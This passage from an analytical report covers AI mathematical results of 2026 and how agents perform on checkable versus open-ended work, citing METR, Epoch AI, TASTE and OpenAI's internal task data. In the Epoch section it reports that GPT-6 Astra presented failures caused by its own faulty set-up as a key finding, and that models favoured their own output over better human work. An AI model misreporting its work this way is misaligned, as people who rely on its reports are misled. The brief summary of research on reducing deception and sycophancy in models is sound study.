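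The low score also reflects the rules, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an 18-page proof about another Erdős problem grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean because the program had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite. One of the unsolved problems asks whether five is the smallest number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Five weeks later, OpenAI's new results, listed in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), included a proof that five colours are not enough.

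### An old question about sums

One of Astra's five solutions shows how a new result can come from old ideas. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number can be in such a set of a given size. Doubling from 1 gives the four-number set 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is 7 instead of 8.

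Doubling produces a set of $n$ numbers whose largest is half of $2^n$. The best earlier construction reduced this to 22% for large sets. Erdős conjectured that the percentage can't fall below some fixed positive value, but Astra disproved this by showing that it can be as small as one likes.

Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the proof uses linear algebra. Astra built a sequence of ever larger square tables of fractions whose determinants shrink towards zero, then used these tables to construct the sets. A determinant measures how much a table stretches or squashes space. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that more natural. Students learn about determinants in their first year, so the new part was the choice of tables and the link to Erdős's question.

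No model could have recalled this solution, because none existed. The First Proof project provides similar evidence from outside Erdős's problems. It collects research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have never posted online. Tao reports that in the project's second round, for seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems gave a passing answer, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

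### Search guided by a score

Solving some open problems means constructing an object rather than proving a theorem, such as finding the tightest way to fit circles into a square. A program can then score each attempt. Google's AlphaEvolve has a language model write programs that construct such objects, scores the results, keeps the best programs and has the model improve them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that on 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the best known result on 23 and equalled it on 36. It therefore fell short on the other eight. Liu observes that such systems search a narrow space that people have fixed in advance, and the model's job is to prune it.

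In August 2026 three mathematicians working with Claude found the first known Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, filling a gap that had been open for two decades. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a candidate in moments by comparing about 223,000 pairs of rows. The month before, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to find a formula that refutes the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when one can undo a system of polynomial equations. Others verified it within a day.

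A method that people had already developed and an automatic check explain a good deal of AI's success in finding elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, and its rank is roughly the number of separate fractional solutions needed to generate all the others. This one has rank 1, because the solution $x = 3$, $y = 5$ generates all the others. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported that November in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*.

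But most open problems require a proof that something is true in every case, rather than an object that a program can score, and a half-finished proof has no score.

### Proofs that needed an idea

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled a question that Erdős had asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with many more pairs. It built them using existing tools from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers and which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Quanta Magazine reports that Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Within weeks, mathematicians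 had improved the result and used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which each item gets a colour, and each link between two items leaves exactly one option for the second once the first is coloured. If some colouring satisfies every link, it is easy to find by colouring one item, following the links, and trying another colour if they clash. Puzzles that are only nearly solvable are much harder. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which some colouring satisfies 99% of the links from one in which none satisfies even 1%. (An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of others that experts believe have no efficient solution.)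 It follows that, for many practical optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is NP-hard (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

Proofs of this type convert a problem known to be hard into a puzzle of the new kind. They encode each choice as a long string of answers, with enough repetition that comparing a few answers will probably expose a fake. The usual code, the "long code", lists the answers to every possible yes-or-no question about the choice. A "noise test" then compares the answer to one question with the answer to a slightly altered version of it.

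OpenAI's proof also uses a code and a noise test, but the code is unfamiliar. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code is built recursively, with larger cases made from smaller ones, and it differs from both the long code and the known shorter one. She also noticed that the paper borrowed earlier results without explaining how they could apply despite known proofs that certain approaches are impossible. She wrote this on the night of the release, when nobody had yet fully understood the argument, so her view of its originality was a first impression.

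People were also close to part of this result. Three weeks earlier, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had rushed out a 95-page proof of a weaker related statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, after hearing rumours about OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the proof a milestone in its own right. According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), the students had constructed a new error-correcting code for it. Experts evidently knew that a better code might be what was missing, but the model still had to find one, and its result was stronger than the one Minzer and the students proved.

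More proofs followed within weeks. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones on certain problems. Scott Aaronson wrote that experts had gone through that proof and understood it. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size. They credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

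The most famous result came on November 20, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. In August, an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but it had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. It drew on decades of earlier work, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

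Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge published the full proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. Landymore (2026) writes in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there is no readable version, and that Alpöge has joked that he made the proof longer than necessary. The proof therefore shows that the system did not need a published answer, but we cannot yet tell how original its ideas were.

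AI proofs don't have to be so opaque. In October, an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the zeros only have to be at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Experts have worked through that proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

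### Why a checker cannot find a long proof

These systems are very unlikely to find long proofs by simply generating candidates until a checker accepts one, as a defender of the argument might suggest. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and each step offers ten plausible choices, only one of which leads to the goal. That makes $10^{100}$ possible routes. A billion computers, each checking a billion routes a second since the Big Bang, would have covered about $10^{35}$ of them. Even if a trillion trillion routes worked, the computers would almost certainly have found none.

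Something has to guide the search. If the model picks the right step with probability $p$ each time, and one learns only at the end whether the proof has succeeded, the expected number of attempts is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{100}$$

If the system chooses blindly among ten options, $p$ is 0.1 and the formula again gives $10^{100}$. If $p$ is 0.5, it gives about $10^{30}$, which is still far too many to try. If $p$ is 0.9, it gives about 38,000, which a well-funded laboratory could try. The checker therefore helps a great deal only when the system already makes nine good choices out of ten.

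Checking each step helps less in mathematics than in software. Tests can show that a change has made more of a program work. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not bring the proof any closer to completion.

Mathematicians get around this by breaking a proof into lemmas, smaller statements that they can prove separately. With ten lemmas of ten steps each and $p$ at 0.5, each lemma takes about 1,000 attempts and the whole proof about 10,000, instead of $10^{30}$. But Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A famous conjecture doesn't come with these lemmas, so an agent that proves the conjecture in a long argument must either have found useful lemmas or have made very few wrong choices without them.

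This counts against the simplest form of the argument, since choosing lemmas, like choosing a research direction, requires judging which of many possible questions are worth pursuing. But a model can find out whether a lemma was a good choice when the proof succeeds or fails, perhaps within hours, so it can practise choosing lemmas much more often than choosing research directions.

The guide also doesn't have to be general. A model trained on a vast number of proofs may have learned to recognize promising steps, much as chess masters recognize promising moves. The arithmetic shows that the system contributes a lot that the checker does not, but not whether that contribution would be useful outside mathematics.

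### How new were the ideas?

In September 2026 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender objected that AI's mathematical results had limited novelty. A fair amount of evidence supported this at the time. Most of the solved Erdős problems had needed only standard techniques. Liu mentions that researchers had suggested key ideas in ten results OpenAI published in August came from their own unpublished work. The big news of September was a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. It also had precursors, and Quanta Magazine describes several, including a 2013 study in which Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated such a breakdown in a related set of equations.

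Even the more original results had their sceptics. In the spring, a GPT model had solved Erdős problem 1196, which concerns collections of numbers in which none divides another. People who had tried it before began by restating it in terms of probability, whereas GPT worked with the original statement. Tao pointed out that the solution still implied a link between numbers and probability. Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", but was not very impressed with what AI had achieved up to then, according to Nature.

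The results of October and November are harder to dismiss in this way. An expert in the field found the code in the Unique Games proof unlike any she knew. Aaronson notes that another proof in the same release speeds up multiplying large tables of numbers, using a completely different approach from earlier records. For the network problem, the human authors credited the AI with the main ideas. If "limited novelty" means that AI only repeats or lightly edits published proofs, these results refute that claim.

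A weaker version of the objection remains, which is that the models combine known methods in new ways. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. It can also take experts a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed an experiment that would help, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) calls the "AlphaZero Test". An AI system would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s using a large body of modern theory, from its elementary statement alone, without access to outside data or theory. A system that succeeded would have had to reinvent that theory or find another way.

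Human mathematicians would presumably fail Sarnak's test too, since they also rely on what others have built, so recombination does little to set these systems apart from people. Their range is more striking. According to Liu, the internal model behind OpenAI's October release attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of results. The results cover number theory, geometry, theoretical computer science and mathematical physics. Most mathematicians would be delighted to settle a few major open questions in one of those fields over a career. This range is good evidence of general ability within mathematics, although every problem in the collection came with a precise statement.

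### How much still depends on the check

The same release shows what can happen when a check is missing or incomplete. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that three days later, OpenAI had formal proofs for about 42% of the papers and had withdrawn three over a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in his field too vague to amount to proofs, so he could not point to a specific error. Liu reports a separate test in which a checking agent called OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. A model can evidently prove a famous conjecture and also write a flawed paper without reliably telling which is correct.

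Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person must still check that this statement means the same as the original conjecture. Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains a large library of Lean proofs, told Quanta Magazine that some of OpenAI's formal versions appeared to prove less than the papers claimed.

Adding a checker can also help a model succeed where it fails without one. GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof for a problem in algebra. Liu and colleagues then used the related model GPT-5.5 in a loop where one agent writes a proof and another looks for errors, and this loop produced a correct proof in 44 minutes. The checker was also a language model and could have made mistakes. Because this was a single problem and the two models differed slightly, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the checking.

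Recall of published answers therefore cannot explain the agents' success in the mathematics of 2026. The agents may still depend heavily on checks, and mathematics cannot rule this out, because mathematicians count a conjecture as settled only once a proof has passed a check.

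## How agents do on work that has no quick check

Evidence of how well agents do on work that has no quick check is slow to collect, because people have to judge the work. A researcher may need an hour to decide whether one research plan is any good, while a program can mark thousands of answers overnight. The studies are therefore small, and several give results for only one or two dates.

### METR's tasks with and without a scorer

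In METR's update of November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues covered work both with and without checkable answers. On the checkable tasks, which are still mostly software, they found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

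The update also included tasks that people must judge. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, similar to those METR builds, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR describes the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Yet according to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Both statements can be true if a design can just reach METR's bar and still not be a test its staff would want to run.

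In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result helps separate the effect of quick checks from that of precedent. Like drafting a contract, the task has plenty of precedent but no quick check. Models have read a great deal of the arguments and criticisms that philosophers have published over more than two thousand years, but no program can tell whether an argument is good. Agents have proved conjectures that defeated every mathematician who tried them, but they fall short of people at judging arguments, as one would expect if quick checks matter more than precedent. This is only one task, though, and judging an argument is a different activity from producing a proof.

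Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human working times in METR's new suite are estimates and that the suite has few judgment tasks. Matt Putz of METR says judgment tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

The trend on checkable tasks is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people's times, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a 27-hour horizon could then be as low as 12 hours or as high as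 62. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

### Tests on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong and colleagues graded the results in October 2026 with a rubric, a list of what they would require from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to AI. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

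The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A simple program could have counted the missing answers, but recognizing that they came from a mistake in the set-up takes some judgment.

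Epoch found that models could generate promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. This doesn't show that the models could pick the best direction from a list, which is a separate skill and the one people often say agents lack.

None of the newer models met the standard in November either, but Hong found a wide gap between the two leaders. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch computes from benchmark scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, scored 166 and 164 on the index and both got 65% on the October work tests. So two models can look equally capable on benchmarks and still differ considerably when people judge their work.

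In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, though they found it bad at software engineering. Which model seems better at real work evidently depends on the profession, so it is too early to conclude that Fable 5.2 is the more general problem-solver.

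The November tests also revealed faults that would matter in almost any open-ended job. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that judges its own work poorly can still improve if it has a test suite, because the test results show what to fix. Without outside feedback, an agent that overrates its first draft has no reason to revise it. This fits Greenblatt's complaint that agents think something is good when it isn't.

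Epoch's standard is demanding, however. Its employees know the organization's readers, style and earlier work, so an equally skilled outsider might fail the same rubric. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, but they still did not meet the standard for employees.

Epoch also removed a task from the evaluation because AI could do it. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop each task that models master, they will keep finding that no model meets the standard. Keeping the old tasks and counting them would give a fairer record.

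### Doing alignment research and judging it

Mathematical proofs and Epoch's reports differ in many ways besides how easy they are to check. Two studies from August 2026 allow a closer comparison because both concern AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. They tried to reduce ten measurable kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

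*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between safety research proposals rather than carry them out. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

The two studies draw on much the same published research, so a difference in precedent is unlikely to explain the contrast. Feedback is a better explanation. An agent trying to make a model less sycophantic can apply a method, measure the result and try something else, so it doesn't need to know in advance which method will work. Someone comparing two proposals on paper has to predict which will work better without testing either.

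This also shows why the first study isn't evidence that agents have better ideas than researchers. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best methods with people's ideas, and whoever can try more methods will usually find a better one. Experiments on small models are cheap enough for an agent to run many of them. If each experiment cost millions of dollars, an agent would have to choose among proposals, much as the models did in *TASTE*.

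The *TASTE* scores are less precise than they look. The standard error of a 60% score on 92 pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.05$$

so the model's underlying rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between 50 and 70%. Reporting the best of several models adds some luck as well. If ten models with no ability at all had guessed their way through the test, the best of them would typically have scored about 58%. The August result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, although it is too far below 77% for chance to be a likely explanation of that gap.

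*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a rerun three months later in which scores were worse: two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The decline may be mostly luck, but the rerun shows no sign of improvement over a period in which agents proved several famous conjectures.

The experts' labels are opinions, and the estimate of 77% for people means that experts often disagree. Nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which would have worked. A model could therefore disagree with the experts because its judgment is better, but that is hard to believe of a model that scores near 50%, because an excellent judge of research should agree with experienced researchers more often than random guessing would.

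### Tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies can also observe how agents do on the jobs their own researchers give them. OpenAI published two reports on this in the autumn under the same main title. In the September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

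By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, as 龙 (2026) reported in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Planning, such as deciding what to do or whether to continue, made up only a small share of the text the agents produced. This is only weak evidence that agents are bad at planning, because a decision takes fewer words than a program, and researchers may prefer to make decisions themselves even when an agent could help.

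The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, measured how often agents succeed. OpenAI estimated how long each assignment would take a person, and what share of them agents completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
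|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents improved quickly on real work but still failed more than half the time on assignments that would take a person an afternoon.

The results by type of work fit the argument about quick checks less well. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes this as stumbling on core software engineering, where quick checks are most common. An engineer can test serving code by measuring its speed and comparing its output with the old version's. If quick checks were the main influence on success, agents should have done much better than 25% on serving code.

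Other possible explanations are that serving code is harder or that the assignments are longer. Serving code is also private and highly specialized, so the agents' models have probably read little code like it, and the agents may do worse for lack of examples. OpenAI's figures can't separate these explanations, but they are evidence that checkability alone doesn't determine where agents succeed.

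### How far do benchmarks overstate real work?

OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, benchmark scores imply time horizons 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Faisal puts the real horizons at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes for Google.

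Naam also compared the company data with *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. The scenario's horizons are more than 110 times as long as those in the company data. Naam thinks forecasters had to extrapolate from benchmarks when they had nothing else, but should now use the real data.

The horizons on the benchmark side of this comparison are estimated from models' scores on Epoch's general index, not measured by METR. They therefore include any error in converting a score into an expected METR horizon, as well as any error in METR's own figures.

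The choice of 80% success also has a large effect, as one can see by applying METR's curve from the first section of this report to OpenAI's figures. If tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours on average, two equations determine the curve's two unknowns, the 50% horizon $h$ and the steepness $\beta$:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness $\beta$ | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
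| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This is a rough calculation from two bands, and the 80% figures extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in either band. Still, it gives the same 16 minutes as Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI. By this calculation, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter, but not dramatically so. Naam finds that the company horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted, but a good part of that gap comes from the success rate he chose.

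High success rates are sensitive to assignments that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. A researcher might give unclear instructions, forget to grant access to some data, or change their mind halfway through. If a share $u$ of assignments fails in this way, the curve becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1-u}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Suppose an agent's 80% horizon would otherwise be a fifth of its 50% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues found on METR's tasks. If 10% of assignments fail whatever their length, the 50% horizon falls by about a quarter and the 80% horizon by more than half. If 20% fail this way, the agent can't reach 80% success at any length, so its 80% horizon is zero however capable it is. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible and unclear tasks, but companies record whatever their employees ask for. Naam addresses impossible tasks among the objections to his analysis.

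Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so an agent with a 16-minute horizon may be only slightly weaker than one with a 30-minute horizon. Naam's ratio for OpenAI would drop from 33 to about 18 if it were measured from 30 minutes instead of 16. However, Fithian's result comes from METR's tasks and may not hold for work inside a company.

At 50% success, the calculation gives OpenAI's agents a horizon of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR reports for the best public models. This gap could come from whose working time is counted, since contractors can take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced staff and METR's are for capable outsiders, the horizons could differ twelvefold even if the agents were equally capable. Other corrections would widen the gap. For example, ErnestScribbler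 found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises METR's horizons by 28 to 47%.

So agents probably do less well inside companies than on benchmarks, but the factor of 33 is not a reliable measure of the gap. It is even less reliable as a measure of what quick checks contribute, because real assignments also come with unclear goals, private code and colleagues who interrupt. Each of these would shorten an agent's horizon even if every result were easy to check.

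### Progress that an acceptance test hides

Results on open-ended work are often reported as pass or fail, which can make steady progress look like no progress. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Epoch accepted none of the models' work.

Imagine a rubric with 20 requirements, in which an employer accepts the work only if it meets all of them. If a model meets each requirement with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of acceptance is that probability raised to the twentieth power:

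| Share of requirements met | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A rise from 65 to 82%, as large as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, adds only two percentage points to the acceptance rate, while a smaller rise from 82 to 95% adds 34 points. Anyone who counted only accepted work would report almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden breakthrough. Hong and colleagues expect a similar pattern in the economy, where people will hand over one task after another as AI reaches the standard each requires.

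Time horizons don't have this problem. METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, so some are always at the edge of what a given model can do, and a small improvement shows up at once. Some of the contrast between exponential growth on checkable tasks and failure on open-ended ones comes from how evaluators report the results. On METR's evaluation-design task, the number of useful designs shows no improvement, but the grades rose in a year from clearly below the bar to borderline above it. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

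The table's estimates for high scores are too optimistic, because real requirements depend on one another and some are harder than others. Hong and colleagues suspect that models earn many of their points on the easier items. If the remaining third depends mostly on judgment, going from 82 to 95% could take much longer than going from 65 to 82%.

The acceptance threshold can't explain every poor result either. *TASTE* has no threshold. It counts each pair of proposals separately, so a slightly better judge should get a slightly better score. The newer models did not score better. A threshold is a way of reporting results, but it also reflects how useful the work is. An employer who has to find and repair every mistake in a report may save little time by having an agent write it.

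### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Whether agents remain worse at open-ended tasks than at checkable ones depends on how much of what they learn from checkable tasks transfers. Some transfer seems likely, because the two kinds of work have many parts in common. An agent that learns from programming tasks to keep notes, read documents carefully and review its mistakes can use those habits when it plans a study, but it may never learn from programming which studies are worth doing.

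The philosopher Toby Ord expects agents to plateau at a lower level on tasks that nobody can check. This is plausible because, when no program can score the work, developers have to train on human examples and opinions, and the gains may stop at about the point where the judges can no longer tell good work from better. Checkable tasks don't have this limit, since a proof checker can verify a proof that no person understands.

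Anthropic, by contrast, describes the skills it measures as improving together. If training builds a general ability, we would expect this pattern, along with Epoch's finding that most benchmarks rank models in a similar order. However, most of these measurements cover tasks that are easy to grade, and scores can rise together without coming equally close to human level.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Kapoor called METR's new open-ended tasks a welcome change and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

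These positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that in two years a model's scores, as a percentage of what skilled people achieve, rise from 40 to 120 on checkable tasks and from 20 to 50 on open-ended ones. Both scores have risen together, as Anthropic says, and the gap between them has widened from 20 points to 70, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say. Ord makes a different claim, about where the open-ended score will stop rising. Testing it would require scores on the same open-ended tasks over several years, which neither METR nor Epoch has yet.

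Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It found that progress sped up on three of four measures when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of working and receive more reinforcement learning. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. All three measures focused on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are hard to check.

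The fourth measure, from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. A program can score these answers too, but models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. This suggests that the gains carried over poorly even to another kind of checkable task when models had few chances to use the check. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

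Some people think that agents' weak judgment has not slowed AI research much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that no bottleneck it observed would prevent further acceleration. If poor judgment were a serious obstacle, one might expect it to have appeared as a bottleneck by now.

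There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Anthropic's researchers can still supply the judgment that agents lack, so the company can speed up even if the agents' taste doesn't improve. The estimate also relies in part on Epoch's index, which measures progress on benchmarks and could rise twice as fast while open-ended skills barely improved. And outsiders can't fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

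The disagreement matters a good deal for forecasts. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Such a system would have to choose research directions as well as pursue them. For the forecast to hold, agents would have to, within about a year, either acquire the kind of judgment that *TASTE* tries to measure or run experiments with so few resources that they rarely need that judgment.

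## Tests that vary how familiar a problem is

The ideal test of how much agents rely on published work would compare their results on equally hard problems with and without such work, but testers can only approximate this. Developers rarely disclose all of their models' training data, so testers look for problems that are unlikely to appear in it, and these usually differ from familiar problems in other ways too.

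### Questions a model can't have read

One approach is to test a model on problems that appeared after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* mentions an informal example, in which Ethan Mollick had GPT-5.6 Sol play *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's cutoff. The model beat a randomized daily challenge that it can't have read about. But the game is a sequel, and players have written a great deal about the first one, so much of the strategy may carry over. New exam questions have the same weakness, because examiners reuse ideas. The approach also works only for a while, since the next model will have a later cutoff and may have read the problems.

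Testers can instead keep their questions secret. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two versions of Chollet's benchmark, consist of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the public training puzzles introduce all the basic knowledge a solver needs. Official scores come from private puzzles that developers have not seen.

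A puzzle that has been kept private can still be familiar to a model. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check, and train it on the reasoning that produced them. After millions of such puzzles, a private one of the same kind is hardly new to the model. The foundation believes this happened with both versions of the benchmark, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which Gemini 3 received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the benchmark uses.

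Even a small, narrow system can score fairly well on such puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

A third approach is to train a model only on text from before a given date, then ask it about later discoveries. For example, one could train a model on text from before 1905 and see whether it can work out special relativity, which Einstein published that year. The tester knows the right answer and knows that the model hasn't read it. Sarnak has proposed a stricter version, in which a system is denied modern theory and has to settle the Ramanujan conjecture.

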